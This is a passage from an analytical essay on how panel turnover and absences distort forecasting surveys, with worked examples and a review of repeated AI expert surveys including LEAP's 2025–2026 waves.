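The share who left is a percentage of the people in the first wave, while the share who are new is a percentage of the people in the second. In the example, the stayers' first-wave mean is 27.5% and the leavers' is 10%. Because 20% of the panel left, the departures raise the average by 0.2 × 17.5 = 3.5 points. Suppose the stayers also lower their forecasts by one point on average, and the organisers recruit 20 new people whose mean forecast is 40%.

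| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers' revision | 26.5 − 27.5 | −1.0 |
| Leavers | 0.2 × (27.5 − 10) | +3.5 |
| Joiners | 0.2 × (40 − 26.5) | +2.7 |
| Whole change | 29.2 − 24 | +5.2 |

The organisers would announce a rise of more than five points, though the people who answered both times had become slightly more doubtful. High turnover doesn't always have this effect. If the 20 recruits had averaged 9%, they would have offset the departures exactly, and the mean would have fallen by one point.

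The size of the leavers' part depends on how many people leave and how closely leaving is tied to opinion:

*leavers' part = −r × √(share who left / share who stayed) × standard deviation of the old answers*

*r* is the correlation between a person's old answer and whether she left. When people with low answers are more likely to leave, *r* is negative and the mean rises. The table shows how far the mean shifts for a panel whose answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points.

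| Share who leave | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 | All leavers from one extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 2.25 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 12.0 |

A change in the median is harder to break down than a change in the mean. An analyst can still remove the leavers, update the stayers' answers, add the joiners and record the median after each step. But she can't calculate the change at each step from each group's size and median alone, and the change from updating the stayers' answers isn't the same as their average revision. If three stayers move from 10, 30 and 50 to 28, 30 and 70, their median stays at 30 even though two of them raised their answers by 18 and 20.

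Many people can also leave a panel without changing its median, and then one or two more departures can move it sharply. In the panel of 100, all thirty people with low forecasts could leave and the median would still be 30%. If people with high forecasts leave instead, the median stays at 30% through 39 departures, drops to 20% with the 40th and reaches 10% with the 41st. Real answers are usually more evenly spread, so the median moves more gradually. When a fifth of a panel leaves, the median of the remaining people's old answers must be between the old 40th and 60th percentiles. When half leaves, as about half of the XPT's experts did, it can be anywhere between the old 25th and 75th percentiles.

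### Turnover among economic forecasters

Reports on the SPF traditionally give one figure summarizing the forecasts of whoever answered that quarter. In *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011) warn that this confuses changes in expectations with changes in membership. They recommend following individual forecasters over time or, if a single figure is necessary, averaging over a sub-panel whose members stay the same.

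Following individual forecasters also shows changes that an average can hide. Engelberg and colleagues drew an arrow from each forecaster's answer in one quarter to the same forecaster's answer in the next. Between the surveys before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, nearly all the forecasters lowered their estimates of that year's growth, but some became more certain and others less.

Clements reports that other researchers thought analysts could ignore turnover only if organisers recruited at random from a stable population and people's decisions to answer were unrelated to their beliefs. Those researchers saw no evidence for these assumptions.

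A fixed sub-panel shrinks quickly, because people skip surveys as well as leaving for good. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, estimated how often members of the American panel answer the question on inflation. A regular member who answers in one quarter has an 84% chance of answering in the next, while one who skips a quarter has a 41% chance. For occasional members, the chances are 69% and 3%. If these chances depend only on whether the member answered the previous survey, a regular member who has just answered has about a 73% chance of answering the survey a year later, but only a 50% chance of answering all of the next four surveys.

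Comparing two waves of an AI panel held a year apart can keep many more people in the analysis than including only those who answered every wave. Researchers could also compare each pair of neighbouring waves and add up the average revisions. This keeps most people in each comparison, but the total no longer describes any single group.

The effect of turnover depends on how the people who leave differ from those who stay. Capistrán and Timmermann checked whether poor forecasters were more likely to leave, looking only at people who had made at least ten forecasts. Long-standing members were often less likely to leave than newer ones. Past accuracy was significantly related to leaving for only a few of the variables being forecast, and in many of those cases the more accurate forecasters were more likely to leave.

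Clements found a somewhat stronger link. In the last survey before people left for good, their squared errors in forecasting current-quarter growth were about 50% larger than other people's. Their inflation forecasts were no worse in that survey, but they were slightly worse across the last two surveys combined. He points out that the cause may run the other way, since someone planning to leave may put less effort into her forecasts.

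Leavers' accuracy is only indirect evidence of how far their departure moves the mean, though. If one leaver's forecast is far too high and another's is far too low, both are inaccurate, but losing them hardly changes the mean. It matters more whether leavers err in the same direction, which Clements also measured. Their forecasts of current-quarter growth were about 0.036 percentage points lower than other respondents'. On average, 1.4 of about 39 respondents left after each survey, so the departures would have raised the mean by roughly 0.001 points. Permanent departures therefore had a negligible effect on the mean in that series, partly because economists disagree little about a quarter that is already under way. AI experts disagree far more about 2040, so the same rate of departure could matter more.

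Newcomers can have a larger effect when many arrive at once, as they did in the American panel after the Philadelphia Fed took it over. Newcomers' fourth-quarter distributions for inflation had about 50% more variance than usual, so one or two newcomers in a panel of 39 raise the average variance by about 2%. If half the panel were new, the average variance would rise by about 25%, and the forecasters would seem to have become much less certain.

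### Absences in the European panel

*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) examines nearly 25 years of the European Central Bank's survey. More than 130 forecasters have taken part, but over half don't answer regularly, and many stop answering for long stretches. When someone with an unusual forecast or a very wide distribution skips a survey, the combined distribution changes even if nobody has changed their view of inflation.

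Panelists seem to be absent most often when their forecasts matter most. Johnson and colleagues report that the panel was especially unstable during periods of economic stress. Clements mentions research by López-Pérez in which fewer people answered the European survey when uncertainty was high, possibly because forecasting then takes more work. An AI panel could have the same problem if a major breakthrough kept its best-informed members too busy to answer the next wave.

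People who answered more often made smaller errors. That suggests absences aren't random, although the difference may partly reflect which quarters each person answered. Someone who took part mainly in turbulent years would make larger errors than an equally able colleague who took part in calm ones.

Organisers often deal with absences by averaging the answers they have, or by carrying forward each absent member's last answer. Carrying answers forward would have kept the mean at 24% in the example of the 100 experts. But if a fifth of the answers are carried forward and everyone's belief has risen by ten points, the mean will rise by only eight, and the organisers' procedure will have made the panel look anchored.

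Johnson and colleagues developed a method that estimates what an absent forecaster would have contributed from the answers of the others. If two people usually agree and one is missing, most of her weight passes to the other. If nobody's forecasts resemble hers, the method replaces her contribution with a constant. In either case the combined forecast becomes less certain, because it has lost a source of information. They tested the method on year-ahead inflation, using 16 of the most frequent participants. These are the typical errors relative to those of a simple average of the available forecasts:

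| Treatment of absent forecasters | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Simple average of those who answered | 1.00 |
| Carry forward each absent person's last forecast | 1.03 |
| Fill in each absent person's own average | 1.05 |
| Weight people by their recent accuracy | 1.13 |
| Infer the missing contribution from the others | 0.92 |

The new method improved the forecast distributions much more than the single-number forecasts, mostly during the pandemic and the later surge in inflation. But it also estimates each forecaster's weight from past outcomes, so its advantage doesn't measure how much harm the absences did. A panel forecasting AI in 2040 has no outcomes yet from which to estimate those weights.

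The simple average also did well in the American data. Capistrán and Timmermann found that methods which estimate the best weight for each forecaster perform worse when forecasters come and go, because these methods need long, overlapping records. A panel on AI that tries to give more weight to its best forecasters will have the same difficulty if they don't stay long enough to build a record.

### Do dissenters leave Delphi studies?

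There is little evidence that dissenters leave Delphi studies and so inflate the consensus. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, a systematic review, mentions this only as a possibility, as do Gargon and colleagues. Schifano and Niederberger found that most of the health studies they reviewed didn't discuss why people left.

The data on how many panelists leave are better. In 31 studies that Gargon and colleagues examined, typically 80% or more of the people invited to the second round of voting took part, though in the four studies with the lowest response only 45%, 50%, 52% and 64% did. Response was about 1.4 percentage points lower for every ten extra questionnaire items and about four points lower for every 50 extra panelists.

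Niederberger et al. surveyed participants in a three-round Delphi study on the terminology of childhood language disorders, comparing 156 people who had completed all the rounds with 23 who had dropped out. Lack of time was the most common reason for leaving. The dropouts felt that the study had taken more of their time, liked the questionnaire less and paid less attention to the feedback than those who finished. This fits the idea that people leave because taking part is a burden.

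But only 40% of the experts answered this follow-up survey, and dropouts who agree to fill in another form about the study are probably not typical of dropouts. Someone who left because she was annoyed at being outvoted may well have ignored the second request. With only 23 dropouts, any percentage reported for them has a margin of error of up to about 20 points. The comparison was about people's experience of the study, so it can't show whether the dropouts had held minority views on terminology.

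In at least one Delphi study, the people who left had a different outlook from those who stayed. *Development and Validation of the Midwifery Interventions Classification* reports that 12 midwives, about 15% of the midwives' panel, didn't answer the second round. Their average rating of the quality of care was 2.25, compared with 2.79 among those who stayed. By the formula above, losing them raised the panel's mean rating by only about 0.08, or an eighth of a standard deviation. The correlation between rating and leaving was about 0.3. That may overestimate the usual figure, because the researchers compared several characteristics and this was the only one on which the midwives who left differed significantly from those who stayed. The rating was also a background question, not one of the items on which the panel sought consensus.

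Other studies lost different kinds of people at different rates. In *What should be discussed when considering an induction of labour?*, 60% of professionals and 50% of parents dropped out between rounds. The share of professionals who were parents themselves rose from half to 65%. In *A modified Delphi to inform development of a multidimensional diet quality score*, the panel shrank from 23 people to 13, and the share with expertise in food and nutrition policy rose from 74% to 85%, even though six people with that expertise left. If these groups had different opinions, the change in membership would have affected the results.

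*STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies* compared leavers' earlier answers with stayers' by calculating each participant's average score in the first round and plotting the two groups' averages side by side. An average over many items can hide a real difference. If the leavers had rated half of the items two points higher than the stayers did and the other half two points lower, the two groups' averages would be the same. Comparing the groups item by item avoids this problem but produces some differences by chance.

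### When weighting works

If an organiser knows which kinds of people have left, she can give more weight to similar people who stayed. Suppose a panel has 60 industry researchers and 40 academics. Half of the industry researchers say 50% and half say 30%, while the academics all say 20%, so the mean is 32%. Half of the industry researchers then leave, and nobody changes their forecast. The organiser counts each remaining industry researcher twice to restore the original balance between the two groups.

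| Industry researchers who leave | Mean without weights | Mean with weights |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 28.6% | 32% |
| The 30 who said 30% | 32.9% | 38% |
| The 30 who said 50% | 24.3% | 26% |

Weighting corrects the mean when departures are random within each group. If the less optimistic industry researchers leave, weighting makes the mean less accurate, because the organiser doubles the weight of the remaining industry researchers, who are more optimistic than those who left. In that case, the shortage of industry researchers had nearly offset the extra optimism of those who stayed before the organiser applied the weights.

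She could do better by also weighting on old answers, which she has on record. In the panel of 100, ten of the thirty people who said 10% are still there. Counting each of them three times restores the mean of 24%, but the mean then depends heavily on those ten people. If everyone's answers contain independent random errors of the same size, the weighted mean of the 80 answers is only as precise as an unweighted mean of about 62. This method wouldn't work if all thirty had left, because there would be nobody with that view to count.

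Even weighting on old answers fails if people leave because of what they think now. Suppose that during the year ten of the thirty doubters come round to 30%. The other 20 still believe 10%, but they are tired of being outnumbered and stop answering. The true mean of the original panel has risen from 24% to 26%. All 80 remaining members say 30%, however, and this is how the different methods describe the year:

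| Method | Apparent change |
|---|---|
| Compare the two published means | +6 points |
| Use only people who answered twice | +2.5 points |
| Weight the stayers by their old answers | +6 points |
| True change in the original panel | +2 points |

Weighting counts the ten panellists who stayed and changed their answers as thirty. A matched sample is more accurate here, but it isn't always the best choice. If the people who left had done so for unrelated reasons and the ten who stayed were typical of all thirty, the true change would have been six points, and the weighted figure would have been right. The recorded answers are the same in both cases, so the organiser can't use a statistical test on them to tell which case she has.

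### The worst the missing answers could do

Even without knowing why people left, an organiser can calculate the lowest and highest means that the full panel could have had. In the first example, 80 people answered the second wave, with a mean of 27.5%. The full panel's mean would have been 22% if the 20 missing people had all said 0%, and 42% if they had all said 100%. The first wave's mean was 24%, so the panel's average could have fallen by up to two points or risen by up to 18. For probability forecasts, the width of this range in percentage points always equals the percentage of answers that are missing.

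Few people would believe either extreme, and Clements describes a narrower range suggested by Engelberg and colleagues. They include everyone who answered either survey, and assume that the revisions they can't observe fall within the range of those they can. Suppose 80 stayers revise by an average of +2 points, with individual revisions from −10 to +15. If the 20 leavers would have revised within the same limits, the average revision for all 100 people is between −0.4 and +4.6 points. If 20 people have also joined, their earlier answers are missing too, and the range for all 120 becomes −2 to +6.3.

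This assumption can also be too strong. If none of the stayers had revised, the range would shrink to zero, even though the leavers might have dropped out because they had changed their minds. Clements similarly says that the method may fill in the gaps too cautiously if the people who answer both surveys differ systematically from the others.

It can be more useful to ask how far the leavers' forecasts would have to have moved to cancel the reported change. If the stayers raised their forecasts by an average of five points and 20% of the panel left, the leavers would have to have lowered theirs by an average of 20 points. If half the panel left, an average fall of five points would be enough. A reader may find a 20-point fall far-fetched but a five-point fall quite possible.

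When the question asks for a date, a missing panelist could name any year or say "never", so the mean has no upper limit, but the median often does. If 20% of the answers are missing, the full panel's median must be between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the answers received. With 10% missing, the limits are roughly the 44th and 56th percentiles. Once half of the answers are missing, the full panel's median could be anywhere.

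### Finding new people and keeping the old ones

A refreshment sample is a group of new people drawn from the same population as the original panel. It can show whether the remaining members still represent that population. In the example where 20 doubters had stopped answering, everyone left in the panel said 30%. If the organisers then surveyed 100 new experts and about 20 of them said 10%, they would learn that the doubters' view was still common outside the panel. The newcomers' mean would be about 26%, with a standard error of 0.8 points, so chance would be unlikely to produce the four-point gap.

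For a refreshment sample to work, the organisers need a list from which they can draw new people at random, such as the authors at certain conferences. If they replace leavers with acquaintances of the stayers, the recruits will probably share the stayers' views. Experts who dislike being outnumbered may also refuse the first invitation, which would leave them underrepresented in the new sample as well as in the panel. Newcomers may answer differently because they lack practice, or because the field has attracted new kinds of people since the panel began. Reporting their answers separately at first is therefore safer than adding them to the old series.

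Organisers can also try to prevent departures. *Methodological Review on Delphi Technique* recommends getting written consent to later rounds, sending reminders, keeping the gaps between rounds short and inviting back people who missed one. These measures may not be enough. The study on induction of labour left two weeks between rounds and sent three reminders, and still lost 52% of its participants. But inviting people back takes little effort and gives dissenters another chance to be counted. *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* describes a plan to invite all panelists to the second round, even if they had missed the first, partly to avoid a false consensus.

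The best remedy depends on why people are missing. Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, in *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, distinguish between people whom researchers can't locate, people who don't respond to messages and people who refuse. An AI researcher who changes employer may lose the email address the organisers have for her, and offering a reward won't bring her back if the offer never reaches her. In a large American study of older people, those who had named someone who could help find them were more likely to answer the next survey, by 18.5 percentage points in 2018. Part of that difference is probably because committed participants are more willing to name a contact.

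Payment should help most when people leave for lack of time, but it can retain some groups better than others. Suppose that, without payment, 30% of each group in the earlier panel of 60 industry researchers and 40 academics leaves at random, so the expected mean stays at 32%. Now suppose that, with a modest payment, only 5% of the academics leave, but 25% of the better-paid industry researchers do. Total attrition falls from 30% to 17%, but the mean drops to about 30.8%. The organisers would have a larger panel and a less accurate average, though weighting by employer would correct it in this case.

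The organisers could spend the money on finding out what the leavers think instead of paying everyone more. Suppose 20 of 100 panelists have left. The organisers choose ten of them at random and offer each a generous fee to answer only the main question. If all ten reply and their answers have a standard deviation of about 10 points, the estimate of the full panel's mean has a sampling error of only about half a point. If five of the ten refuse, they represent about ten of the 20 leavers, and the worst-case range for the mean is still about ten points wide.

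## Did the same AI experts change their forecasts when asked again?

Two projects have surveyed the same AI experts again many months later and published how their answers changed. In 2019, 49 machine learning researchers gave a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that was 14 years later than the one they gave in 2016, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. Between 2025 and 2026, 264 members of LEAP as a group came to expect slightly more impact from AI. That rise is probably not due to chance, although one in nine of them moved a long way in the opposite direction.

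### Forty-nine researchers, three years later

The first AI researcher survey got replies from 352 people in 2016. Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to all of them again in 2019. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their own answers from 2016. The team also surveyed a new sample of conference authors. These are the dates by which each group saw an even chance of the milestone:

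| Group | Year asked | Date | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2016 respondents | 2016 | 2058 | 42 |
| New sample | 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| The 49 | 2016 | 2062 | 46 |
| The 49 | 2019 | 2076 | 57 |

The apparent stability of opinion between the two full samples could hide a delay like the one among the 49, because the new sample was asked about an easier milestone. That milestone was machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2016 milestone covered every task and also required machines to be cheaper than human workers. People should expect the easier milestone sooner, so the new sample would probably have given a date later than 2060 for the old one.

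The 49 respondents answered the 2016 question in the same form both times. Those who named years in 2016 named years again in 2019, and those who stated probabilities did so again. New wording therefore can't explain their shift. AI Impacts, the project behind the 2016 and 2022 surveys, had warned that much of the 2019 data wasn't comparable with its own. Under a post by Grace (2022), a member of Zhang's team replied that the matched panel was an exception, and a member of the 2022 survey's team agreed.

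The team's tests found that the 14-year shift was not statistically significant. The way they combined the answers is another reason not to read it as 49 people each adding about 14 years. They turned each person's three answers into a smooth probability curve with two settings, a shape and a scale in years. They then built the group's curve from the median shape and the median scale, which can come from two different people. An invented panel of three shows what can happen:

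| Panelist | Shape | Scale | Even chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 60 years | 42 years |
| Second | 2 | 20 years | 34 years |
| Third | 4 | 30 years | 110 years |
| Group | 2 | 30 years | 50 years |

If the third panelist lowers her scale to 20 years, her own date moves to 73 years away. That is still the latest of the three, so the median of the three dates stays at 42 years away. But the median scale falls from 30 years to 20, which moves the group's date from 50 years away to 34. Jumps this large are less likely with 49 people. Zhang's team chose the method because earlier research had found it more accurate and less sensitive to extreme answers. Readers would still need the individual revisions to know whether most of the 49 moved their dates later.

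The choice of method also affects comparisons between surveys. Zhang's team got 2058 from the 2016 answers, while AI Impacts, which averages people's curves instead, got 2061 from the same answers and 2059 from the 2022 survey. Comparing Zhang's 2058 with AI Impacts' 2059 would suggest a one-year delay, but AI Impacts' own figures show the date moving two years earlier.

### Who answered the second time

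Of the people who didn't reply in 2019, 29% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 14% of those who replied. In the 2019 sample, researchers educated in Asia had timelines for HLMI that were 49% shorter than those of researchers educated in North America.

Losing people who had studied in Asia should push a panel's date later. They made up about 25% of the original 352 respondents. If their timelines are half as long as everyone else's, a fall in their share from 25% to 14% lengthens the typical timeline by roughly 8%, or a little over three years. In 2016, the 49 people who later replied again gave a date four years later than the full sample did. The similarity between these two gaps may be a coincidence, because no characteristic was significantly related to replying once the team considered them all together.

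This difference can't have produced the 14-year shift, since the same 49 people gave both sets of forecasts. But it limits how far the shift can be generalized to the field. The matched sample includes only 14% of the original respondents, and it has too few researchers educated in Asia to show whether they revised their forecasts differently from others.

Researchers in the 2019 survey were also far more optimistic about some narrower tasks than those in 2016. They gave an AI system an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, while the 2016 respondents had said 2059. Zhang's team suggests that progress in language models may explain the change. Researchers could reasonably expect a bestselling novel much sooner without expecting machines to do every task any sooner. It would be useful to know whether the 49 moved the first forecast by decades and left the second alone,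 because anyone who did so was probably not just repeating old numbers.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked new conference authors nearly the same questions as in 2016 and got 738 responses, a rate of 17%. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 to 2059. AI Impacts described the timeline as about eight years shorter, but six of those years were the time that had passed between the surveys.

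In both years, the median respondent put the chance that HLMI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction, at 5%, but the mean rose from 9% to 14%. The rise must have come largely from people who were already above the median, or from a new sample with more very worried people. Zhang's survey, which took place between the two and used a slightly different question, found a median of 2%.

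AI Impacts planned to find out how individuals' answers had changed, so it contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the same questions again. Murphy and colleagues list this as one of only two earlier attempts to match AI experts' answers over time. But AI Impacts' account of the survey, last updated in May 2023, reports results only for the whole sample. A third answer from the 49 experts would show whether their shift to later dates lasted. It would also give each of them two revisions, enough to check whether the first predicts the second.

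The largest shift in the series came in the 2023 survey, where Grace, Stewart and colleagues found that respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047, about 13 years earlier than in 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and many researchers probably changed their minds. Recruiting from more conferences and journals doesn't seem to explain much of the shift, but the field was also growing quickly, and newcomers may have joined because they expected fast progress. The published averages don't show how much of the shift came from newcomers and how much from existing researchers changing their minds.

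### How LEAP recruits and questions its panel

LEAP should make such changes easier to follow because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Murphy and colleagues recruited experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. They found candidates through sources such as highly cited papers, leading conferences, think tank staff lists and contributors to large AI models, and participants could recommend others. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public as separate groups.

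Of the 4,013 experts eventually on the lists, 280 (about 7%) completed at least one survey. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts on the original lists but 28% of those in the first wave. For employees of leading AI labs, the shares were 18% and 8%. The institute corrects for this by giving underrepresented groups more weight, which hardly changes the typical median forecast. This suggests that the imbalances it measured had little effect on the typical forecast, but weighting can't show whether experts with strong views on AI were more willing to join than others from the same kind of employer.

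LEAP sends out five or six forecasting questions about once a month, repeats some of them annually, and plans to continue for at least three years. Panelists answer alone, once per wave, with no teams or debates, because the XPT's debates had generally failed to resolve disagreements. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 per survey, and superforecasters earn half as much. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90. LEAP also pays prizes for accuracy and for well-written explanations.

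LEAP gives panelists background information with each question and, where possible, recent figures. This saves time, but Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that it may make panelists' answers less independent. It could also lead panelists to revise their forecasts when their expectations about growth haven't changed. When LEAP asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, it showed panelists a current figure of 2%, and the median expert said 18%. A newer draft of the study behind the 2% gives a range whose midpoint is 4.1%. If LEAP repeated the question with that newer figure, a panelist who assumed ninefold growth both times would raise her forecast from 18% to about 37%.

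### How many people left?

Expert completions fell by 23% between LEAP's first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. The early drop could affect comparisons of answers to the question LEAP has since repeated, because that question was in the first wave. For comparisons that start with the second wave, a large early loss is less worrying than the same loss spread over many waves.

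The published counts are not quite consistent. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, but their table of the recruitment lists includes only 280. The other 59 may have joined on a participant's recommendation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts in the second wave. If that was 23% fewer than in the first, the first wave had about 360 experts, more than the 339 reported for all three surveys.

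One possible explanation is that the institute divided the loss by the second wave's count instead of the first's. If so, the first wave had about 340 experts, and the true loss was 19%. Adding about 60 superforecasters would bring the first wave to roughly 400 people, about two thirds of whom (264) also completed the eighth wave.

Superforecasters were slightly less likely than experts to drop out between the second and third waves, even though they were paid half as much for twice the time. Policy researchers left most often, at 7.2%, and economists least often, at 1.7%. The professions gave similar forecasts on most questions, so a different mix of them would hardly change the panel's average. Differences between those who left and those who stayed within each profession could matter more, and the institute could check for them by comparing the two groups' first answers.

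### What changed by the eighth wave

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and was the first to repeat a question. The question uses the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. A leading brand of windscreen wipers is at level 5, credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists divide 100% among the levels that AI might have reached by the end of 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute then calculates each person's average level.

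These are the group averages, using only people who answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from credit cards to electricity. Departures and new recruits can't have caused the rise, because this is a matched sample. The passing of time doesn't explain it either, because the date in the question stayed at 2040.

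Among the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% ended within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than that. The institute's summary gives no margin of error, but a rough one can be estimated from these percentages, which fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. At least 200 of the 264 were probably experts, so the standard error of their average change is about 0.06 levels, and for the 60 or fewer superforecasters it is about 0.12. Both groups' averages rose by more than three times their standard error, which independent mistakes would rarely produce.

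The split between 15% and 11% makes the rise look smaller than it was. If the changes followed a bell curve with those two tails, the average rise would be only 0.08 levels, but the actual average for the two groups together was between 0.20 and 0.25. Either the large upward moves were bigger than the large downward ones, or many of the people who stayed within a level rose slightly.

Random error could still explain most of the variation in how individual forecasts changed. If nobody had changed their view and every answer contained an independent error of about 0.6 levels, roughly a quarter of panelists would appear to have moved by more than a level. A dissenter whose forecast fell from 8.5 to 7.3 may have lost confidence in AI or may have divided up her percentages more carelessly the second time.

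It seems unlikely that the people who left lowered their ratings enough to cancel the rise. If a third of the first wave is missing, they would need to have lowered their ratings by about half a level on average, while those who stayed and read the same news were raising theirs.

The experts became more optimistic, but they moved mainly toward level 8, where AI matters as much as electricity, and much less toward level 9, where it rivals the Industrial Revolution. The share of matched experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among all the experts in each wave, the average probability of level 8 or above rose from 63% to 70%, while that of level 9 or above rose only from 32% to 35%.

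### News, feedback or imitation?

Panelists had good reasons to raise their forecasts. In LEAP's fourth wave, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system's score on a test of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which panelists could have read, that the median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

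A commenter on that article objected that the score represented only five of 15 problems. The four best earlier systems had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The improvement was therefore less dramatic than the percentages make it seem, though the score was still far above the median forecast. A panelist who raised her other forecasts after reading about the result would be learning from evidence, even though it came from the panel's organisers.

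It is less clear why the superforecasters moved nearly twice as far as the experts. They rose by 0.39 levels and the experts by 0.20, which cut the superforecasters' distance from the experts' average from 0.36 to 0.17. They could have seen the experts' higher forecasts in the published results. Moving the usual 30% of the way toward advice would account for 0.11 of their rise, leaving 0.28, which is still more than the experts' 0.20. But the margin of error is large enough that ordinary advice-taking plus the same response to news could account for the whole difference between the groups.

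But imitation can't fully explain the superforecasters' shift, because on other questions in the eighth wave they expected faster progress than the experts did. Their median date for most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. They expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. In LEAP's first three waves, the experts had usually expected more progress when the two groups disagreed.

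The superforecasters may have been correcting a known mistake. In September 2025, between the two answers, the institute reported that superforecasters in the XPT had underestimated AI progress even more than experts had. People who take pride in their accuracy have a strong reason to act on such a result. The institute could test this explanation by asking panelists whether they had read the finding, or by sending it to a random half of them before a future wave.

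Even within a wave, panelists may have different evidence. METR, which tests AI models, updated its results on 8 May 2026, three days before the eighth wave closed. The update showed that a new Anthropic model could do tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability, twice the length LEAP had given as the current record. Most panelists were forecasting three to four hours for the end of the year. Panelists who answered in April couldn't have known that AI had almost reached that length, but those who answered on 10 May could have. Analysts could separate the two groups using the time of each answer.

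### When the panel forecasts its own opinion

Some LEAP questions ask experts to predict the panel's own future answers. This lets the institute score forecasts on matters that official statistics don't cover, but it makes changes in the answers harder to interpret.

One question in the first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The first version of the paper by Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal, building on an objection by another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, pointed out that the expected share of panelists choosing a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario.

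Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to say so anyway. Her answers then depend on exactly what the organisers ask:

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 20% |
| How likely is it that most panelists will say progress was rapid? | 20% |
| What share of panelists will say so, scored by squared error? | 26% |
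| What share will say so, scored by absolute error? | 10% |

LEAP scores this kind of question by squared error, so her best answer is 26%, the average of 90% and 10% weighted by their chances. If every expert reasoned this way and expected the same split, an average answer of 23% would mean that they saw only a 16% chance of rapid progress. If they trusted the panel's judgement less, the same 23% could mean something very different.

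Probably few panelists did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. The answers may therefore be a mix of beliefs about AI and predictions about the panel.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario, and made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the project. Karger defended the design, saying that even a panelist who would always call progress rapid can usefully forecast what colleagues will say. He also argued that the mistake did not greatly affect the paper's main findings, each of which was supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the results stood, but replied that one question can't separate a person's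 view of AI from their view of the panel, and proposed asking about each separately.

Asking both would be even more useful when LEAP repeats the question. If the average answer rises from 23% to 30%, panelists might think rapid progress has become more likely. They might instead have read the published results and learned that their colleagues are more easily impressed than they had assumed. Or some might have understood the question properly for the first time. Answers to a direct question about the chance of rapid progress would change only in the first case, if people answered honestly.

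Turnover also complicates the question, because the answer depends on who will be on the panel in 2030. If sceptics keep leaving, a well-informed panelist should raise her forecast of the share who will say "rapid", even if she has not become more optimistic about AI. The AGI question has the same problem, since it asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Someone who expected less progress than that would still have to choose "slow", because there was no lower option. If they later came to expect the slow scenario itself, their answer would not show that their expectations had risen.

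The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a more informative use of the scenarios. In the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts that assumed a particular speed of AI progress. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The organisers can compare these answers with later forecasts. If progress is rapid and panelists in 2031 still forecast 1.5 million deaths for 2050, they will have changed their forecasts much less than they said they would, unless other news about the diseases explains it.

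### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which only one had been solved at the time. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 30% or less, and another quarter at 81% or more.

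An AI system solved one of the problems within about a year. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges* that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down under some conditions. An unreleased model produced the proof by coordinating up to 10,000 AI agents. A forecast of 20% by the end of 2030 would have implied about a 4% chance in the first year, if the chance had been the same every month.

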